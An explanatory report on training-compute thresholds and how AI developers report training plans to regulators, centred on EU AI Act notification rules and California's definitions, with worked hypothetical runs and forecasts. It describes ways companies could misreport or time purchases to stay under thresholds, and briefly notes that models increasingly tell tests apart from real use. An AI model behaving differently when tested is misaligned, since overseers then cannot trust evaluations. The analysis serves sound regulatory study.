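# How AI developers report training compute and training plans to regulators

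## What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, governments have used it to identify the developers they want to hear from, and a company whose model exceeds a set number of operations takes on duties that smaller projects do not have. The developer chooses the size of the training run, rents or buys the machines and counts the operations, often months before anyone outside the company hears of the model. Regulators therefore have only some facts and noisy signals about a plan the developer already knows. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warned that oversight of the most advanced AI often relies on what companies say about themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure that information.

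### Operations, chips and clusters

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A model has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training corrects them repeatedly, so the totals run to 25 digits and more. Engineers also rate hardware in FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than amount. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the same speed, that chip would take about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

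Developers use many chips at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), both of which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Several chips sit in one computer, called a node, and a fast network joins the nodes into a cluster. A data centre supplies the building, power and cooling. No cluster reaches its peak speed in practice, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a training run achieves is called its utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training on one common type of chip.

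Some companies own their clusters, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most developers rent, and that outside China they rent largely from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### From raw data to a finished model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model. Staff first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

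Post-training turns the base model into one people want to use. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards the better attempts. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also use synthetic data, which is training examples generated by an algorithm or another model.

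Pre-training used to account for nearly all training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. In about September 2024, researchers found ways to improve reasoning by putting far more compute into reinforcement learning, so a figure for pre-training alone now leaves out a growing share of the total.

### Why governments ask about compute

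Training compute is available sooner than capability test results or user numbers. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would rather measure the capabilities directly, but capability tests require a trained model, and user numbers require a released one. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to, since a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and an outsider can in principle check it without reading the developer's code. Checking is easier because chips are physical objects that a government can count and only a few firms make, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms, as Sastry and colleagues observe.

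Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws" that relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and models with lower loss have generally done better at useful tasks. Larger training runs cost more, too. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for one ten times as large, at a price they call rather optimistic. A compute threshold therefore mostly exempts universities and small firms.

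Training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk because compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to harm. A compute threshold can miss a small specialised model that is dangerous and include a very large one that is harmless, so Heim and Koessler would use thresholds only to select models for a closer look.

### One run, from budget to release

Suppose a developer decides in January to train a new language model and release it in December. Managers approve a little over $610 million for computing, enough to rent 35,000 chips for the year at $2 per chip-hour. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The plan assigns 20,000 of the chips to one pre-training run of ninety days, from May to July. At 35 per cent utilisation, the run will use 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A few dozen employees have read the plan.

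In January, the cloud provider knows the customer's name, the type and number of chips, and the length of the contract. (If the developer had bought its chips, the seller would know how many it shipped and to whom, but little about what happened afterwards.) From the contract, the provider can calculate the most computation the customer could perform, which Heim and colleagues call the customer's "compute budget". Running all 35,000 chips at full speed for a year would perform 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twenty times the planned training run. But a company that planned no large training run and wanted the chips to serve its existing users might sign the same contract. Unless a law requires the developer to disclose its plan, the regulator knows less than the provider. It may have to rely on press reports of the deal and estimates by outsiders such as Epoch AI, which has used the power capacity OpenAI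 disclosed for its data centres to estimate how many chips they could hold.

From February to April, the developer trains many small models to find out which design to use for the expensive final run. Epoch AI notes that people often call these experiments "derisking runs". Together with synthetic data and models that never reach the public, they account for most of the compute spending. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. In the imaginary case the share is 14 per cent, so a regulator who obtained the whole year's bill and mistook it for the cost of the final run would overstate that cost about sevenfold. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They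 also measure spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher.

**Pre-training (May to July)** is the easiest stage to see from outside. The 20,000 chips work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the open internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect readings of this activity to keep their service running well. Billing records alone give a ceiling of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for this stage, three times the true figure, and readings of how hard the chips are working bring the estimate down towards it. Providers do not see the run's code, data or settings, because they design their services to protect customers' secrets. A provider could therefore tell a regulator that a large training run was under way and roughly how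 large it was, but not what was being trained.

The developer has the logs and monitors the loss daily, but it may still lack an exact total for the compute used. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the precise compute behind a model.

How useful a provider's information is to a regulator also depends on who the provider is. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024, so its suppliers together could have seen all of its computing. Google and Meta run their own data centres, where the provider and the developer are the same company. A provider can also compete with its customers. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

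Post-training, in August and September, is harder to observe from outside than pre-training. In reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers, so a provider may have trouble telling the two apart. The chips also need to exchange fewer updates than in pre-training, so a developer can more easily spread the work over several sites. The provider also can't easily identify work that the developer did earlier. If an older, larger model wrote some of the training examples in March, only the developer knows how many operations that took. Whether those operations belong in the new model's total depends on the definition, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) treats a version of that question as open.

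From October, employees use the finished model to write code and help with research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this period is nearly invisible to outsiders, because a model that only employees use generates none of the user complaints, press coverage and independent tests that a product on the market does. Regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, since regulators need information to oversee these systems but can compel it only through oversight. In December the developer announces the model and outsiders can try it. Before a US executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting duties (President Trump revoked it in January 2025), the US government typically learned of a new advanced model at this point, according to Sastry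 and colleagues.

### Finished compute, planned compute and capability

At different times that year, the regulator lacked three kinds of information: the size of a finished training run, the plan for a future one, and what the resulting model could do. People tend to group these together as "transparency", but they call for different remedies.

A finished training run leaves evidence of how much compute it used, including chip-hour invoices, electricity meter readings and logs. The developer and regulator may still disagree about what to count, and the regulator may have no right to see these records.

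For much of the year, neither the developer nor the regulator knows what the model will be able to do. If a regulator asked in January for a list of the model's future capabilities, even an honest company could only guess. Bengio and colleagues write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The developer still learns what the model can do some months before everyone else.

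The plan is the hardest of the three to check. The developer knows it in January, but the run does not exist yet. The chip contract sets an upper limit, and in the imaginary case the limit is twenty times too high to be of much use. The regulator wants to know what the developer intends to do, which can change for ordinary business reasons.

OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to be a case of this. Epoch AI estimates, from outside and with some uncertainty, that OpenAI trained it with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, which had not happened before in the series. The new reinforcement learning methods made it possible to cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more time, and competitors were pressing. Epoch AI also thinks it likely that GPT-4.5 had itself started out as an attempt at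 "GPT-5". Had a regulator asked early on how much compute GPT-5 would take, OpenAI could have answered in good faith and been badly wrong. (The smaller run also produced the better model for many tasks, coding among them, so here a fall in compute went with a rise in capability.)

Now suppose the imaginary developer tells the regulator in January that it plans a run of 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then in July extends the run by ninety days because it is pleased with the results. The total doubles to about 1.1 × 10²⁶. The regulator cannot tell from the January statement and the final total whether the developer changed its mind or lied. Expensive runs need careful planning, which produces dated budget approvals and chip schedules. These records show what managers believed at the time, so they can help somewhat if the regulator is able to obtain them.

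### Misreporting and distortion

One way a developer can make itself look smaller than it is is misreporting, or giving the regulator a false or incomplete statement. For example, it could claim that its pre-training run was really six separate models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, all just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* lists this excuse among the drawbacks of compute as a regulatory measure, along with the claim that much of the computing added nothing to the final model.

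The other is distortion, in which the developer changes what it does so that the regulator draws the wrong conclusion. Suppose the regulator reviews large chip contracts every March. The developer rents 10,000 chips in January and waits until April to rent the other 25,000, so in March it looks like a mid-sized customer with mid-sized plans. Waiting sets the developer back, since its experiments run on fewer chips for three months. But its statements are true and its invoices are genuine, so an inspector who compared its statements with the provider's records would find that they agree.

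## Where thresholds are set and which models they catch

A developer that misreports or distorts usually wants to stay below a reporting threshold, the amount of training compute (or hardware) above which a legal duty begins. Lawmakers try to set the threshold low enough to catch the models that worry them and high enough to exempt the rest. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The imaginary developer's planned run of 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but under the 10²⁶ that California uses to define a "frontier model". Extending the run by ninety days would take it over California's threshold too.

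### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to show regulators which models could cause large-scale harm and to make their developers invest in studying the risks. They would also let a law tie some precautions to the threshold immediately, provided that these can be lifted if they prove unnecessary. They argue that lasting safeguards should rest on better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. Pistillo and colleagues take much the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article for the Institute for Law and AI. They would use the threshold to trigger further scrutiny and establish a procedure for updating it.

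Compute works well as a threshold measure because a developer can estimate it early, an outsider can check it, and large amounts are expensive. Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade. For a given design and training method, a company that uses less compute to escape the law gets a weaker and probably less dangerous model, which is part of what the regulator wanted.

But designs and methods change. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's ability as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, usually at a small fraction of the cost. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the European threshold, could then perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, causes a similar problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes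 that the small model can keep much of the large one's performance, and that it becomes harder to see where that performance came from.

Models also sometimes gain abilities suddenly as training compute increases. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, but scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers, which hides steady progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that getting the whole answer right is often what matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. If they are right, a regulator can't tell how dangerous the next model will be from the last one's scores, and a threshold based on those scores could be too high.

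The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a broader criticism in 2024, questioning whether compute tracks risk well enough to regulate by and warning that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that some of these problems are real but think she misunderstands the purpose of a threshold, since a first filter can be crude if a closer look follows. This answer works well for harmless models above the threshold, because the closer look will clear them, but much less well for dangerous models below it, which don't get a closer look. Heim and Koessler leave those partly to other laws, and say that most rules for AI should not depend on training compute.

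### How many models are above each threshold

The levels 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP come up repeatedly. Epoch AI calls any model above 10²³ FLOP "large-scale" and notes that some regulatory frameworks use that figure. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 such models in April 2024 and another 86 that might qualify. About a year later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number at 324 or more. Epoch AI separately lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 22 that it thinks fall below that level but cannot rule out. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP.

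| Training compute above | Rough cost of renting the chips for a run of this size | Models identified by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $70,000 | at least 324 (May 2025) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million | 33 (to mid-2025) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $70 million | 2 (to mid-2025) |

A threshold of 10²³ would thus have covered about ten times as many models as one of 10²⁵, including some from quite small developers. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues found, companies built 71 on their own, universities built two, and government institutions built two.

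These are outside estimates, and their errors are large compared with the gap between some models and the threshold. Six of the 33 models have estimates of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, barely over the European threshold. For another eight, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, Epoch AI gives no figure and infers from the model's quality and the developer's hardware that the training run must have been large enough. Where a company publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

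In November 2026 the list still ended with models from mid-2025, so it can't be used to count today's models. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly above the estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. Yet Epoch AI also reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok-3, the largest run would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026.

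Grok-3 was far ahead of its rivals, so some pause was likely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines in late 2024 claiming that bigger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. It says the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them, but argues that the race isn't over. Public data can't show whether companies paused or instead trained larger models but published too little for anyone to estimate their size.

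### A forecast for 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models the European and American thresholds would cover. In April 2025, they counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶.

They started with the total computing the world would devote to AI. One source put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They then assumed 40 per cent of this computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to serving users, running experiments and other work.

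Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes, in the uneven proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for 90 per cent of all training compute, or 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the models in that band averaged 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, eight of them would use it up. Kumar and Manning filled each band with simulated models until the compute ran out, then counted how many models were above each threshold. They repeated this with the largest model's assumed share of the compute ranging from 5 per cent, which leaves room for twenty models of that size, to 50 per cent, which leaves room for only two.

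One forecast puts the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 per cent intervals. In the forecast, each year adds more models than the year before. The median of 165 is five times the 33 models on Epoch AI's list.

A month later, Epoch AI published projections for a range of thresholds. Its median projection for 10²⁶ was about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The mid-2025 list with Grok 4 added has only three models, but it leaves out more than a year of releases, so we can't use it to judge whether the projection has failed.

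Other data can test parts of the forecast. Kumar and Manning's slower source assumed that the stock of computing available for AI would grow 2.25-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the supply of chips seems roughly on course. The assumption that 40 per cent of compute goes into training released models is less certain. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 10 to 23 per cent of research and development compute spending at three companies, and that spending excludes the compute used to serve users. If other companies are similar, and Kumar and Manning started from the right total, 40 per cent is much too high, and so is the forecast.

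The number of models that a law actually covers will also differ from the forecast. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model available only in China, for instance, and that the European duties may not apply to some older models. Companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own, but the forecast leaves them out. It also draws on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones.

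### Why one fixed number ages

A threshold becomes outdated partly because training runs grow. A threshold that once covered a few leading models comes to cover dozens of ordinary ones, and a regulator with a fixed staff has less time for each. This is a reason to raise the threshold.

More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that, every nine months, better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equally good language model. The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Thirty months later, in December 2026, it should take about 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as good as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2024. To keep covering models of the same ability, the EU would have had to cut its threshold tenfold by then.

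If the EU had instead wanted to keep the threshold at the same distance from the largest runs, it would have had to raise the number to about 5.6 × 10²⁶, assuming fivefold growth a year. The two aims are both reasonable, but they lead to thresholds more than 500 times apart. Although the exact figures depend on trends that may not have held, the aims would still conflict if growth were slower. Heim and Koessler therefore say it is not obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall. They would also consider what regulators learn about the models above it, how many people want to misuse AI, and how well society can cope with attacks and accidents.

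Training compute has become even harder to interpret as developers have shifted more of it into reinforcement learning. GPT-5 is the clearest example. Epoch AI thinks it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many tasks. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labels low-precision. If that is about right, GPT-5 was under California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

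Developers can also improve results after training by letting the model work longer on each answer. This uses inference compute, the computing spent on running a finished model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that a regulator who ignores it may underestimate a model, because developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. It proposes a combined score:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

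The letters a and b are weights. For example, two models might each have 10¹¹ parameters. Producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP and a 5,000-token answer about 10¹⁵. The first model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and gives 500-token answers, while the second took 10²⁵ and gives 5,000-token answers. With both weights at 1 and logarithms to base 10, the first scores 26 + 14 = 40 and the second 25 + 15 = 40. If the weight on inference is halved, the scores are 33 and 32.5.

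The proposal gives no values for the weights, so a regulator couldn't use it yet. It also gives up one advantage of training compute, which is that a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts. Whoever runs the model decides how long it works on each question, and can change that setting the day after release. A regulator would have to choose a standard setting, perhaps the highest the developer offers, and hope that nobody builds software to exceed it.

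### Other triggers

A law could define its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. A regulator could use these forecasts to plan its staffing.

To apply the rule, though, the regulator has to know the size of the largest run in the world, which a company in another country may be keeping secret. The threshold can also move abruptly. Before Grok-3, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵, so the rule would have covered models from 5 × 10²⁴ upwards. Grok-3 would have raised that threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵ in a single day. A developer halfway through a run of 2 × 10²⁵ would no longer have been covered, because a competitor had trained a larger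 model.

Whether the rules should stop covering the developer depends on why the regulator was monitoring it. A model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a larger one is built. But Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the companies that first reach a new level of ability may give others time to study it and prepare defences before it spreads. On that view, it makes sense to concentrate on the newest models and stop covering older ones.

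Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and Heim and Koessler rank them above compute as a guide to risk. The regulator needs to know both the results and how hard the testers tried, since a half-hearted test can make a capable model look weak. Neither test results nor user numbers exist before training, so Heim and Koessler would use them only alongside a compute threshold, with tests to find the most capable models and user numbers to find the most widely used. Another candidate, effective compute, adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. That would solve much of the ageing problem, but the regulator would have to measure how efficient each company's methods are, and companies guard those methods closely.

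Company size is much easier to establish. California combines it with compute, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained or begun to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and that, including its affiliates, had annual revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Revenue appears in company accounts, which auditors already check. But it doesn't measure the size of the company's models. The imaginary developer spends $610 million a year on chips. If the money comes from investors and its sales are only $100 million, it stays outside the category however large its models become.

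A law could instead base its threshold on research spending, which would catch this developer in its first year. That would also count experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which a threshold on one training run may miss, and a company would not fall below the threshold just by using a more efficient algorithm. But the regulator would need the company's internal accounts, because the same chips serve customers and run experiments at different times, and the company decides how to divide the cost. The regulator also could not tell from total spending which model to examine.

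### Who can change the numbers

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new act of Parliament and Council. Kumar and Manning note that the Commission can raise or lower the threshold. As of December 2026, there is no confirmed change to the 10²⁵ figure.

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The review covers both the 10²⁶ compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold, and the department took public comments until 1 June 2026. Under the law, the department must consider how early a developer can know that the rules will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the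 law's purpose. Capability tests do badly on the first criterion, and a threshold tied to the largest training run does badly on all three, so the department has good reason to keep a fixed compute threshold in some form. It can only recommend changes, so the 10²⁶ threshold stays in force until the Legislature amends the law.

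## The European Union: notice before training is finished

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of knowing that it will. The notice can be due months before the model is finished. The rules are mainly set out in Articles 51 and 52, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the details. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

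### Which models and companies the rules cover

The duty to notify falls on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duty applies wherever the company is based. Selling access online, offering a chatbot and posting the model for download all count as putting it on the market. So does using the model only inside the company, if that use is essential to a product or service for others.

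Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A weather model trained with the same compute would fall outside these rules, because it can do only one kind of task.

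The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. A developer that does not intend to release its model in Europe would therefore seem to owe no notice. The Commission expects notice from companies that plan or carry out a training run "with a view to" a European release. The guidelines do not directly address a company that has not decided where to release its model, and a company that wanted to delay its notice could leave that decision open.

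A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. As a rough test, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 1.8 × 10²⁵. If the original model poses systemic risk and the second company can neither find out nor estimate its training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In that case, a company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify this model would have to notify the Commission only because the original developer had kept its training compute secret.

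### From estimate to notice

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission relies here on recital 112, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act. According to the recital, training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

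The Commission wants providers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. The total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and other later training, and some of the compute used to generate synthetic data. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must track the compute it has used and expects to use, and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

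This monitoring continues after release, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March and spends another 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning in June. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, exceeds the threshold, so the company must notify even if it sells the improved version under a new name. But a company that carries out six separate pre-training runs of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each has six models below the threshold, provided it does not combine them.

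### When does a company know?

Article 52 does not specify who has to know that a model will pass the threshold, or how sure they must be. A company could argue that nobody knows how large a run will be until it is nearly over, since a fault or a budget change might stop it early. On that reading, the company would give notice hardly any earlier than if the duty began when the model passed the threshold.

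The Commission sets a lower bar, taking the view that a notice may be due once the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. The word "can" matters because it covers a company that could have made an estimate but avoided doing so. A more recent Commission note, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes the duty more loosely, as notifying "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". The "can reasonably foresee" wording fits the recital better because the recital is about what companies are able to know.

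The imaginary developer that approved a run of 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in January would find it hard to justify delaying its notice. Its experiments from February to April might change the design, but the run would have to shrink by more than four-fifths to stay under the threshold. If managers approved the plan on 15 January, the notice was due by 29 January. If the company had instead treated the January figure as provisional and made its official estimate on 30 April, the day before pre-training began, it would have notified by 14 May, about three and a half months later.

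### A run that passes the threshold after an extension

The date is harder to determine when a plan starts below the threshold. Suppose a smaller company rents about 3,300 chips, which together perform 10²³ FLOP a day, and starts an eighty-day run on 1 September 2026. The planned total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with no synthetic data or later training to add. The company doesn't have to notify, and it doesn't. However, the Commission allows a 30 per cent error in the estimate, and an error that large could put the true figure over the threshold. On 20 October, managers approve another forty days, which brings the planned total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

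| Date in 2026 | Event | Compute used by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Pre-training starts | 10²³ FLOP |
| 20 October | Managers approve the extension | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 November | Two weeks after approval | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 19 November | Original end date | 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 9 December | Total reaches the threshold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 29 December | Extended run ends | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

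The duty arises on 20 October at the latest, because by then the company knows the model will pass the threshold if training goes to plan. It must notify the Commission by 3 November, when it has used barely half of the new total. If it waited until the model passed the threshold and then took the full two weeks, the Commission would hear just before Christmas, about seven weeks later and within a week of the end of training.

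The duty may arise even earlier. Suppose the head of research recommended the extension in an email on 6 October, and managers at this company nearly always follow such advice. The extension was then arguably already "reasonably likely", and the notice would have been due by 20 October. If the original plan included an extension whenever early results were good, the company may have had to notify before training began. An outsider who knew only the dates of the run could not tell which deadline applied. The Commission would have to judge from the emails and minutes how likely the extension had looked at the time.

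If the plan had included 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning after the eighty days, the first estimate would have been 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company would have had to notify on that basis.

### What the notice contains

Article 52 requires providers to supply the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, the Commission asks for the estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers send this information through EU SEND, a secure online platform. The filing template may require more.

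The compute estimate and the method used to produce it are a small part of a training plan. The imaginary developer's notice would give its total, which is 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training plus whatever it expects to use on later training and synthetic data. The Commission's description of the notice does not require the company to say that it has rented 35,000 chips, that pre-training will run from May to July, or that it hopes to release the model in December. The description also does not mention the training data, the location of the cluster or the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The account of the method may reveal some of this, since one common way to estimate compute starts from the number of chips and the hours they run.

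The guidelines also do not expressly require a provider that has already notified the Commission to send a new figure when it expands its training plan. If the imaginary developer doubled the size of its run in July, the Commission might keep using the January estimate until it asked for a new one.

Companies that stay below the threshold send no notice. The Commission receives a figure from a company that expects to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but not from one that expects to use 9.9 × 10²⁴, although the second company's calculation most needs checking. Once such a model is on the market, the Commission has another source, because providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used, and must show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. But a provider that releases its model free of charge under an open-source licence, with its parameters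 public, doesn't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Whether a model is presumed to pose systemic risk depends on its training compute, which the documentation would record.

### Contesting the classification

When a provider above the threshold notifies the Commission, it can argue, with evidence, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission will consider only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The usual argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Those keep improving, so the small company with the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run has a plausible case at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, is about forty times higher. The Commission also looks at test scores, however, so the difference in compute would not be enough to decide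 the case.

A company that contests the classification has to tell the regulator much more about its plan than an ordinary notice would. The Commission expects test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, number of parameters, data and training methods. Any forecasts are informed guesses and may be wrong.

The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption. If a provider argues that its model could help someone make a weapon but that filters will block every such request, in the Commission's view the model still poses the risk, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing it. The filters can count towards that separate duty. The rule also has a practical purpose, because a provider exempted on the basis of its filters would no longer have to tell the Commission whether they worked.

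Contesting does not suspend any duties either. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so a provider that waited for the answer before testing its model would already be in breach. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, which gives companies a reason to notify early. In the example, the notice is due on 3 November and the model passes the threshold on 9 December, so if the Commission agreed within those five weeks, the extra duties would never apply to the company.

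Before rejecting a provider's arguments for an exemption, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. A provider that receives an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

### Models that nobody notified

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative once it learns of it. The provider's duties then date back to the day the model passed the threshold, so a company gains no legal relief by staying silent. If the small company didn't notify and the Commission found out in June 2027, the company would have missed about six months of duties as well as the notice.

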